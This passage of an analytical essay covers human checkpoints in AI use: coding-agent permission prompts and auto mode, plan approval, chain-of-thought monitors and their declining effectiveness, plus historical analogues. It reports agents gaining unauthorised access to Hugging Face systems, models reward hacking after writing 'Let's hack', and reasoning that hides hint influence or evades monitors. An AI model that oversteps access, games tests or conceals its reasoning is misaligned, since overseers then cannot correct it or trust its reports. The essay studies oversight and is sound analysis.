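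Permission prompts probably explain little of the wait, because Anthropic's staff were already using auto mode by default in August. Much of the wait must come from agents that have finished a task or need a decision about what to do next. Removing the prompts can't recover that time, which may help explain why the measured gain was 25% rather than fivefold.

It is also unclear how much the idle time matters. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not examine whether the business needs its agents to be busy. Unlike an idle employee, an idle agent is not paid a salary. If a developer runs several agents at once, most of them will be waiting at any moment even if the developer never stops working, and the company loses only the useful work the idle ones could have done.

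The volume of text is a harder limit. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Hochstein lists the weekly figures by department:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

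At the study's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words. An engineer reading nonstop for all 168 hours of a week would finish less than half of that, so any human checkpoint at this scale has to involve choosing what to read.

Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents, which rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions. Some of this work is building agents that sort other agents' requests, because the agents making the requests can't tell which ones matter most to a busy person. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared these agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

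### Slow people or bad questions

One explanation for the failure of permission prompts is that agents act faster than people can review, and people's attention fades with repetition. The reading estimates and the testers' decline over long sessions both support this explanation, which also fits Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument that agents push people out of the loop.

The other explanation is that designers asked for approval too often. Most prompts concerned routine actions, and the few that mattered looked much like the rest. Auto mode supports this view, since it lets an agent edit files in the project without even an automated review. If those edits never needed checking, asking people to approve them wasted their attention.

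Fatigue alone can't explain the testers' results, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much time to get tired. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, didn't expect danger in a test, or had learned from earlier work to click through prompts.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) examines how well people supervise an AI agent when the approval prompts are clearer. In the experiment, 113 participants who didn't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt explained the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money.

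Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and let through 94% of the actions the task required. Many of the failures were mild. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few would mind. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

These figures are not directly comparable with the testers' 13.6%, because the actions, people and settings differed, but they suggest that people can say no fairly often when they understand the question. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model handled routine actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so asking people fewer questions didn't make them better at answering.

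A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could have chosen "never", but in 81% of cases they chose "ask". When the assistant asked, they usually agreed, and they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. All three groups felt highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection a checkpoint gives.

With only 18 actions, Yan's participants had little time to get tired, so the experiment can't show whether fewer prompts would help someone who faces hundreds. Together, the two experiments suggest that the content of the prompts caused much of the failure and that repetition made it worse. A better test would show developers the same dangerous commands in plain language, a few times a week, on projects they care about.

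### Reviewing a plan instead of a command

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. They also see it before the agent has done much work, so changing course wastes little. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. Users can rule out an approach by rejecting a plan, but if they reject a single command, the agent may soon attempt the same thing another way.

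A high rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. A user may reject a plan because it would put a button in the wrong place. A fair comparison with the study of testers would require an experiment that hides a harmful step in a plan, and Anthropic's figures don't include one.

People may also adopt the agent's judgment without noticing. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. The work involved decisions with more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly assigned the option that the agent favoured. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if each decision had two options and the agent had no influence. Following the advice was not necessarily a mistake, but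 the important choices in a plan may still be the agent's even when an expert has approved it.

### Fewer questions for a person to answer

The automated check could also make human review practical by picking out a few actions for a person to examine, as bank software does with suspicious transfers. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and the check performs as it did in March. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 of the 9,990 safe ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would examine about 48 instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous.

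Two dangerous actions would still get through without anyone seeing them. But the user could correct some of the false alarms, and might judge better than the check what they had agreed to. Anthropic instead sends blocked actions back to the agent first, because it wanted to avoid interruptions. That was a product decision, and the same software would allow a different one.

Other companies have made different choices about when to stop their agents. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of the plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. ChatGPT Actions and the default version of Manus ask users to allow an action without explaining it, so users have to guess what they are approving. OpenAI's Codex offers several approval modes and can confine the agent to part of the computer. GitHub's coding agent can save its work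 to a separate branch of a project but can't add it directly to the main version, where it would start to affect other people.

People still make some decisions in Claude Code too. When the check blocks an action, the agent may ask the user for permission. By default, the check never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so users who want to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

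In many companies, the main human check now comes after the agent has finished. Adobe and Nuro, two customers that Anthropic names, let agents complete a task or work overnight before engineers review the pull requests. This doesn't slow the agent down, but reviewers see a poor decision only after the agent has built on it. They may also look less closely than before. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found that code written partly by AI received fewer recorded comments and reviews than code written by people alone, and was added to projects faster.

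The competition view fits much of this story. Waiting for approval slowed work, nothing required all rival products to keep the prompts, and many users had turned them off before Anthropic changed the default. The European right to a human decision covers matters such as refused loans, not shell commands. But if Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, the prompts were stopping few dangerous commands, so their removal is weak evidence that competition would remove a checkpoint that worked. Those who think people choose whether checkpoints are removed can point to the designers, who decided what a prompt displayed, how often it appeared and how many misses to accept in return for fewer interruptions.

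## AI reasoning that people can read

Even when nobody approves an AI agent's actions in advance, people can often read the reasoning that led to them. Before they answer or act, many AI models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call the chain of thought. For example, a model fixing a payment page may write that the total looks wrong, guess that the page adds tax twice, and decide to test the guess.

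An agent's written reasoning is a record that people can check later, like a paper ballot. The agent doesn't have to wait while they check it, so the record isn't a human-paced checkpoint. Agents write far more than people can read, so developers usually have a second AI model, called a monitor, read the text and pass suspicious cases to a person.

These records became important in 2026. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, with Cullen O'Keefe, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in the agents' reasoning and other logs. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run.

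### Why models write out their reasoning

Researchers first noticed that models gave better answers when asked to work through a problem step by step. Developers then trained models to do this at length by having them attempt many problems and strengthening whatever led to correct answers. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results with this method to mid-2023.

Writing helps because of how a transformer works, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can't return to an early one unless the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. A model with *L* layers can therefore carry out at most about *L* dependent steps before it writes anything. After *n* tokens, the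 limit is about

*L*(*n* + 1)

If a model has 100 layers, writing 1,000 tokens raises the limit on its sequential reasoning from 100 steps to about 100,000. The text serves as working memory, and a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can understand a model's reasoning because models learn from so much human writing that they tend to use words as people do. Training also usually rewards only the final result, which puts less pressure on the reasoning than on the answer to look acceptable. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could catch far more cheating on coding tasks than one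 that saw only its actions and outputs. The monitor could even be a weaker model than the one it was checking.

### What the record leaves out

A model can write sensible reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor prefers answer B. If the model switches to B and its written reasoning never mentions the professor, that reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer.

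Whether the hint appears in a model's written reasoning depends partly on how hard the hint is to use. Dhoot reports in *Where does hint following and concealment arise* that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out their working when a hint required computation. Korbak and colleagues draw the same distinction between reasoning that a model needs to write down and reasoning that it merely tends to write down, and a monitor can depend only on the first kind.

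*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed a score for how well a monitor can detect such influences from the text. In hint tests, the score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that identifies 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

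*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), by Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and colleagues, distinguishes three reasons monitoring can fail. The text may omit the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that readers can't follow, or the monitor may misjudge clear text. A better monitor can fix the third problem and might help with the second, but no monitor can recover information the text omits.

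### What the 2025 position paper asked for

Korbak and colleagues' position paper has 41 authors, including Allan Dafoe, who proposed military-economic adaptationism. Many of them work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Korbak and colleagues call readable reasoning an opportunity that developers could easily lose, and describe several ways they might lose it.

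Training that rewards only results doesn't specifically encourage a model to keep reasoning in ordinary English, and developers are using more of it. Rewarding the reasoning itself is also risky, because a developer who rewards shorter or more polite reasoning might get text that scores well but no longer reflects how the model reaches its answers. Even a reward for pleasant answers could affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. A new design might also let models do long reasoning without writing it down.

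Training can reward a model's written reasoning without making it less useful to readers. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* finds that the effect depends on how this reward interacts with the reward for the final result. If the model can earn both by reasoning well, its text stays useful. The text becomes less useful when the action that earns the most reward is one it would be penalized for mentioning.

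The paper recommended that developers create tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour, and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It also recommended that they consider the results when deciding what to train and release. For instance, if a model's reasoning became less readable during training, the developer could go back to an earlier version. A developer that adopted a design without readable reasoning could explain that decision in the system card.

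These requests would create a human-paced checkpoint inside the company, where staff would stop to review the test results before continuing. One decision would cover every later use, as it did when the NIH approved a weakened bacterial strain.

Korbak and colleagues thought some ways of training the reasoning directly might make models much safer, in which case a small loss of monitorability could be worth it. They made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users, because a company that showed it would be tempted to train it to look harmless.

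### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

So far, readable reasoning has mostly been a by-product of making models more capable, so developers haven't had to pay extra for it, as airlines do for a second pilot. Once a model can do the same work without the text, producing the text becomes an extra expense.

Developers have reason to want shorter written reasoning, because each token takes time and computing power. A larger model may need fewer written steps than a smaller one. Designers can also let a model do more of its reasoning in its internal numbers, for example by running the same layers several times before each token, a technique called recurrent depth. If the model runs its layers *r* times per token, it can fit the same number of steps into roughly 1/*r* as many tokens.

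The cost of keeping reasoning readable is whatever a developer gives up in money, time or quality compared with the best alternative that people can't read. If two systems do equally good work, and the readable one costs *K*ᵣ per task and the other *K*ᵤ, the extra cost as a fraction is

*K*ᵣ/*K*ᵤ − 1

Suppose a large model solves a task in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, which comes to one cent. A smaller model with more readable reasoning needs 5,000 tokens at $4 per million, or two cents. The more readable option costs twice as much and takes longer.

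*Monitoring Monitorability* comes closest to measuring how much extra computing power readable reasoning requires. It found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and that a developer can match a larger model's ability with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall. How much more depends on the models and tasks compared, so the paper doesn't give a single percentage for the industry. The extra computing power will probably grow as models become able to solve more problems without written reasoning, because if a model no longer needs 1,000 written tokens to solve a problem, producing them is overhead.

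### What tests found in late 2026

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected when it warned of this in May.

One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test solved problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and competition maths isn't the same as planning something harmful. But the results suggest that models can now do much harder tasks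 than before without writing down their reasoning.

Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning contains when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. The study measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well the model can control that reasoning on request. Neither measure directly shows whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

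The ability to work without written reasoning improved as models got better at predicting text during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers measure this by perplexity. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* positions, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of eight means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The main purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. Some changes to the model's design also improved reasoning without text. Later training on rewards and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

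### Losses from capability and losses from choice

A developer that wants a more capable model can hardly avoid lower perplexity or the loss of readability that comes with it. Recurrent depth, rewards for brevity, rewards for how the reasoning looks, and training on other models' text are choices. Each may bring some benefit, but a developer could build a strong model without it.

The effect of reward training is less clear. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* reported that models became worse at controlling their reasoning with more training after pretraining. By November the company had found that such training can instead make them better at it.

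It is also hard to tell how much each cause contributed to the loss of monitorability in any one model. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review on LessWrong, reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, and not to its design or to direct pressure on its reasoning. The review argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend and notes that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, though OpenAI believes this had minimal effect. AISI also warned in Astra's system card that its early estimate of what the model could do without written steps might be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the test problems during training.

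Whether the loss of readable reasoning is inevitable depends partly on which side of this dispute is right. If capability explains nearly all of the loss, every developer will face it, and avoiding certain designs will only delay it. But if developers' choices explain much of it, an agreement on those choices could keep much of the reasoning readable.

Experiments on small models give some support to the second possibility. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two models on several kinds of problem. Gains in ability were only weakly and inconsistently related to monitorability, but the choice of training data mattered a lot. After the usual training, extra practice at following detailed instructions raised the better model's peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 on the measure that multiplies the two shares. Both models were far smaller than Astra, so the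 result may not apply to it.

Developers may also be able to restore what they have lost. Bakker and Anwar added a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. In the terms of information theory, it increases

*I*(*C*; *Y* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*)

where *X* is the request, *C* the reasoning, *Y* the output and *H* the remaining uncertainty. If a reader who has seen only the request thinks that a harmful output is as likely as not, the uncertainty about harm is one bit. If the reasoning makes the reader 90% sure, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text supplied 0.53 bits.

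The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded by other training, including one trained to compress it. It doesn't reward the model for satisfying a particular monitor, so it avoids one of the dangers Korbak and colleagues described. Nobody yet knows how well the gains persist through further training, or whether they will last as models get better at working without text.

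### What developers have promised

OpenAI has made the clearest commitment. In the Astra system card, it acknowledges the decline and writes, "We remain committed to maintaining monitorability." That commitment includes no minimum score and no consequence for falling below one. OpenAI also admits real uncertainty about whether its efforts will succeed. It measured the drop and published it, as the position paper had recommended, and then released the model.

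Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. But some of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is safe came from reading its reasoning, so a less reliable record of that reasoning weakens the case that the model has become safer.

Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the position paper as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their employers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers publish monitorability tests and report the results, but its recommendations are voluntary. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* checked whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed four measures of the quality of the reasoning and the effectiveness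 of monitoring, and found that none had disclosed all four.

Outsiders can verify only part of what developers report. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI released many of its tests in April 2026, but running them properly requires access to the model's actual reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the company protects the exact text because others could use it to copy the model's abilities, including dangerous ones, so the secrecy has a safety reason as well as a commercial one.

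The alternative is to give a few trusted outsiders access. AISI tests some models before release, although it had limited time with Astra and couldn't complete its tests of the model as an agent. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and check specific claims, such as whether monitors cover every internal use of its agents. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Such evaluators could establish whether a model's reasoning is readable now, but they couldn't stop the developer from choosing a less readable design later unless a rule or contract gave them that power.

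Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is diminishing, and wants international coordination to enforce safety commitments. His position is close to the claim that checkpoints disappear unless rivals agree to keep them. Supporters of the competition view can add that better pretraining makes the reasoning record less readable even when no one intends it to. Those who think people can choose whether to keep checkpoints can point to design and training decisions that are still open, and to early evidence that developers can train some readability back in. No developer has yet shown this in a leading model.

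## What the cases have in common and how far they apply to AI

Australia's welfare department deliberately ended a check that worked, whereas the readable reasoning of AI models is weakening although no developer set out to end it. Four of the eight cases contain more than one checkpoint, and these often had different outcomes, so the table below gives each checkpoint its own row. Readable reasoning is strictly a record rather than a checkpoint, but developers face the same choice about whether to accept the drawbacks of keeping it.

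| Checkpoint | Who bears the cost of delay | Would a rival gain by dropping it? | Does one rule bind all rivals? | Can outsiders verify it? | How often it happens | Do people do it well? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of DNA experiments | Laboratories | Yes, a discovery | Mostly, through funding | Partly | Once per project | Apparently | National review mostly ended, local review remains |
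| Third cockpit crew member | Airlines | Yes, a salary | Only from 1948 to 1965 | Yes | Every flight | Adds little to two pilots | Gone |
| Second pilot | Airlines | Yes, a salary | Yes | Yes | Every flight | Yes | Kept |
| Paper ballots that people can count | Election offices | No | Within a country or state | Yes | Every election | Fairly well | Back in the Netherlands and Germany, nearly so in the US |
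| Person matching each trade | Traders | Yes | No | Yes | Every trade | Slowly, with some self-dealing | Gone |
| Market-wide trading halt | Investors who need to sell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Unclear | Added in 1988 and kept |
| Hold on a suspicious payment | Bank customers | A little | Only the duty to repay victims | Partly | A few payments | Too early to tell | Added in 2024 |
| Human order to launch nuclear weapons | The state under attack | Little, if its submarines survive | No | No | After rare alarms | Yes, in the known false alarms | Kept |
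| Human choice of each target in war | The army | Yes | No | No | Constantly | Unclear | Weakening |
| Officer's check of a benefit debt | The department | It had no rival | It had no rival | Only through courts and inquiries | 20,000 times a year | Yes, with payroll records | Gone by 2016 |
| Human part in a loan decision | Lenders and applicants | Yes | In the EU | With difficulty | Every case, or on request | Mixed | Kept in the EU, looser in the UK |
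| Approval of a coding agent's commands | Developers | Yes | No | Mostly through company data | Many times a session | Poorly | Automated by default on several plans |
| Readable AI reasoning | AI companies | Increasingly | No | Partly | Continuously, with AI monitors | Less well than before | Weakening |

### Four explanations

If competition determines which checks survive, a check should disappear when a rival can gain by dropping it and no rule requires everyone to keep it. Five cases in the table meet both conditions: the third cockpit crew member after 1965, floor trading, human choice of targets, human approval of AI agents' commands, and readable AI reasoning. All five checks are gone or weakening, as a simple calculation of what firms gain by keeping or dropping a costly check would suggest. Second pilots and trading halts are protected by common rules, and both remain. Robodebt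 fits this explanation worst, because the department had no competitor.

The rules that these cases have in common may be only part of the reason the checks lasted. Legislators more readily require a check that is cheap or has powerful supporters, and such a check might have lasted without a rule. Rules can also be removed, as the one that required flight engineers was.

Another explanation is that people stop using a human checker once something else can do the job. Inertial computers replaced navigators, and order-matching software replaced specialists. Nothing can yet replace a second pilot who notices that the first has collapsed. The German hand count is a mild exception, since officials could legally have bought machines that keep a paper record. Robodebt again fits worst, because averaged income was no substitute for payslips, as the department's own analysis had shown before the scheme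 began.

Perhaps a check survives when organised people defend it. Dutch campaigners helped to bring back paper ballots, while the people who received false debts in Australia had no such organisation at the start. The case of the third crew member fits this explanation worst, because American pilots had a strong union that fought for the position for years and still lost.

The last possible explanation, that people keep checks that still catch errors, fits several cases. Officers caught false nuclear alarms and second pilots catch mistakes, while testers approved most of the dangerous commands that appeared in their prompts. But Australian compliance officers using payroll records calculated debts correctly far more often than the software did, and the department still removed that check.

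Robodebt therefore fits three of the four explanations badly, probably because the officials who designed it lost nothing when a student received a false bill. By contrast, leaders who launch missiles by mistake may die in the retaliation, and pilots are on board the aircraft they fly. A check seems most likely to last when it still catches errors and the people who decide whether to keep it either would suffer from those errors or have to obey a rule.

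That pattern has exceptions too. Knight Capital skipped a double-check that would have taken little effort, although its own money was at risk. Trading halts have remained in use for decades, although nobody has shown that they calm traders. The pattern is also drawn from thirteen known outcomes, so it will fit those better than it predicts the next one.

### What famous cases can hide

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often checkpoints survive. If 50 out of 1,000 checkpoints survive, and historians write about one in five of the survivors but only one in fifty of the rest, readers will find 10 survivals and 19 losses. The survival rate will look like one in three when it is one in twenty. The bias could also make survival look rarer than it is, because historians don't write about dull checks that nobody has ever attacked.

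A second problem is that some of the cases are too recent to show what will last. A checkpoint with a 2% chance of removal each year has a 67% chance of lasting 20 years but only a 13% chance of lasting a century, so we can't tell from 20 years of survival whether a checkpoint is permanent. Human launch orders have lasted about eighty years, and the European right to a human decision has applied for only eight. Claude Code's automated default was less than four months old in early December 2026, and a serious accident could still reverse it.

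Delaying a technology is also different from preserving a human checkpoint in its use. The general pause on recombinant DNA ended after seven months, but a committee still reads the plan before an experiment starts. If the call not to build mirror life succeeds, there will be no process for anyone to check. Evidence that people can postpone a technology is therefore only weak evidence that they can keep a person involved once it is in use.

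### Two catalogues of technological restraint

That distinction matters for the two largest attempts to collect cases of restraint. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has been listing technologies that people delayed, declined to build or gave up. In a forum comment, Maas put the total at "about 160 candidate cases" and said many needed much more analysis.

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) sorts some of these cases by cause. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, seemingly because nobody thought of it until 1733. Mechanised sawmills made no headway in England for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Treaties ended American weather-control programmes from the Vietnam era. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust". States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons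 programmes they started or considered.

Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than people expected at the time, and than one would predict from rational self-interest. The true number of cases may be higher, because weapons that were planned but never built tend to be forgotten, and people tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries would also explain much of it. It also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, a claim that historians of Japan have rejected. The nuclear programmes are the best evidence on the list, because the abandoned ones can be compared with a rough total of all programmes. Very few of the examples involve a person checking a process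 that is already running.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, applies a stricter test. It collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly fall on others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching what others have written, so this collection also has no total against which to compare its cases. By design, it includes only cases in which someone held back.

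Jeffrey Heninger wrote the first three studies, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion a year, but climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented most research.
- **Nuclear power.** Many countries have blocked or slowed it. In the United States, safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
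- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers could have deliberately infected volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines, which might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. The first such trial for a COVID vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by other means.

Nuclear plants and medical trials both face real checkpoints, since a plant must wait for a regulator and a trial for an ethics board. AI Impacts suggests that these bodies withstand heavy financial pressure because regulators get blamed for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for blocking something useful. Regulators therefore defend the checkpoint to protect their jobs, although this can also make it too strict. Strictness can then reinforce itself, because when fewer reactors are built, engineers learn less about how to build them cheaply and safely, and reactors stay expensive.

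The main weakness of these studies is that the benefits were large for society but not clearly large for anyone who could have acted. A vaccine maker, for example, might have earned little extra from a faster trial. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The cases are therefore a weaker test of the argument from competition than the size of those benefits suggests.

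A determinist can dismiss many of the older examples by saying that those societies were too different from ours. Maas's *No True Scotland* considers five criteria for deciding which civilisations count, including monuments, resilience and a part in starting the industrial revolution. None draws a clear line. If a "real" civilisation is one that built roads and armies, for example, it is circular to be impressed that all real civilisations built them. Maas would include every society and then argue about how much weight each case deserves.

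Heilbroner, by contrast, argued in a later essay that capitalism acts as an "economic force field". On that view, technical change followed a more regular path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome.

A case's relevance to checkpoints depends less on its date than on whether someone could have gained by abandoning a practice that others kept. Japan's warring lords of the sixteenth century are therefore relevant, because those who didn't copy their rivals' infantry lost. Present-day schools that ban phones deserve little weight, because a school has little to gain by allowing them. Heilbroner is right that most premodern cases reveal little about market pressure, but the same is true of many modern cases.

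### What is different about AI

AI widens the gap in speed, and the gap is still growing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. These are one company's figures, measured on its own code. AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

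Faster work produces more to review. The NIH could send grant plans to experts because there were few enough to read, but Anthropic's engineers can't read even half of what their agents write.

The automated check may also be better than the person. In most of the older cases, machines took over the work and people kept judging it. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. If that holds for harder decisions, catching mistakes will be a weak reason to keep people in the process, but other reasons will remain. Only the user knows what the user wanted, and the German court's argument about elections did not depend on people being more accurate than machines.

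Software is also easy to copy. A biologist who wanted to evade the 1976 rules still needed a laboratory and colleagues who kept quiet, but someone who downloads an AI model can run it without any approval step and without anyone else knowing. A checkpoint built into one company's product applies only to the people who use that product.

International rivalry adds to the pressure to remove checkpoints, because American rules don't bind Chinese companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down but thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. One reason he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If he is right, the rivalry limits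 how long a checkpoint can delay development but doesn't rule one out.

Maas observed that countries or companies have most often held back unilaterally when a technology would take a long and uncertain time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. AI companies have something to sell at every stage. They also expect to keep much of the value they create, unlike the people who might have paid for geoengineering.

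Other features of AI make control easier. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an agreement among them could cover most of these models. The companies also need very large data centres, which are hard to hide. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI depends on big facilities and equipment that others can track. But it points out that a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine.

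The amount of computing used to train a model is also hard to judge from outside. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that public estimates have typically been too high. He says most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

New laws and agreements also give outsiders some access, though companies still control much of what those outsiders can publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers have to trust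 METR's judgment of documents they can't see, much as Estonian voters have to trust an auditor's software.

### Approving each action

Nearly every factor in the table counts against having a person approve each action an agent takes. The decisions are frequent, people make them badly, competitors gain by dropping the approvals, and no rule requires them. A law could force every company to keep the approval prompts, but people would mostly click through them without checking the actions. Approving each action makes sense only where actions are few and the stakes are high, such as in a power station's control system, where an operator could study each command and would know what it does.

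### Approving plans and irreversible actions

Plans and irreversible actions are better candidates for human checkpoints. A plan covers many actions, just as one decision about a weakened bacterium covered many laboratories. It is also written in ordinary language, and users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands.

Reading plans may not save time. A developer who spends three minutes on each of ten plans a day uses half an hour, more than twice the time it takes to answer a hundred prompts. But the agent stops ten times instead of a hundred, at moments when the person can still change its direction with little effort.

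Irreversible actions need a person's approval beforehand because no later review can undo them. Developers can reduce the number of such actions. If a system keeps a copy of every file, for example, a deleted file can be restored. If an agent can write only to a separate branch of a project, only the merge into the main version needs approval. The remaining requests for approval should be rare enough for people to take seriously.

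People who use an agent often suffer when it destroys their own work, so they have a reason to keep such stops even if no law requires them. They lose that reason when the damage falls on someone else, as when an agent sends out another person's medical records. It would then probably take legal liability or a rule to keep the checkpoint. Nobody has yet shown that people reliably spot a dangerous step inside a plan, and if they can't, plan approval could disappear as the prompts did.

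### Sampling records afterwards

People could instead read a random sample of what agents have done, as election officials read a sample of ballots. If a fraction *p* of records contains a serious problem, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

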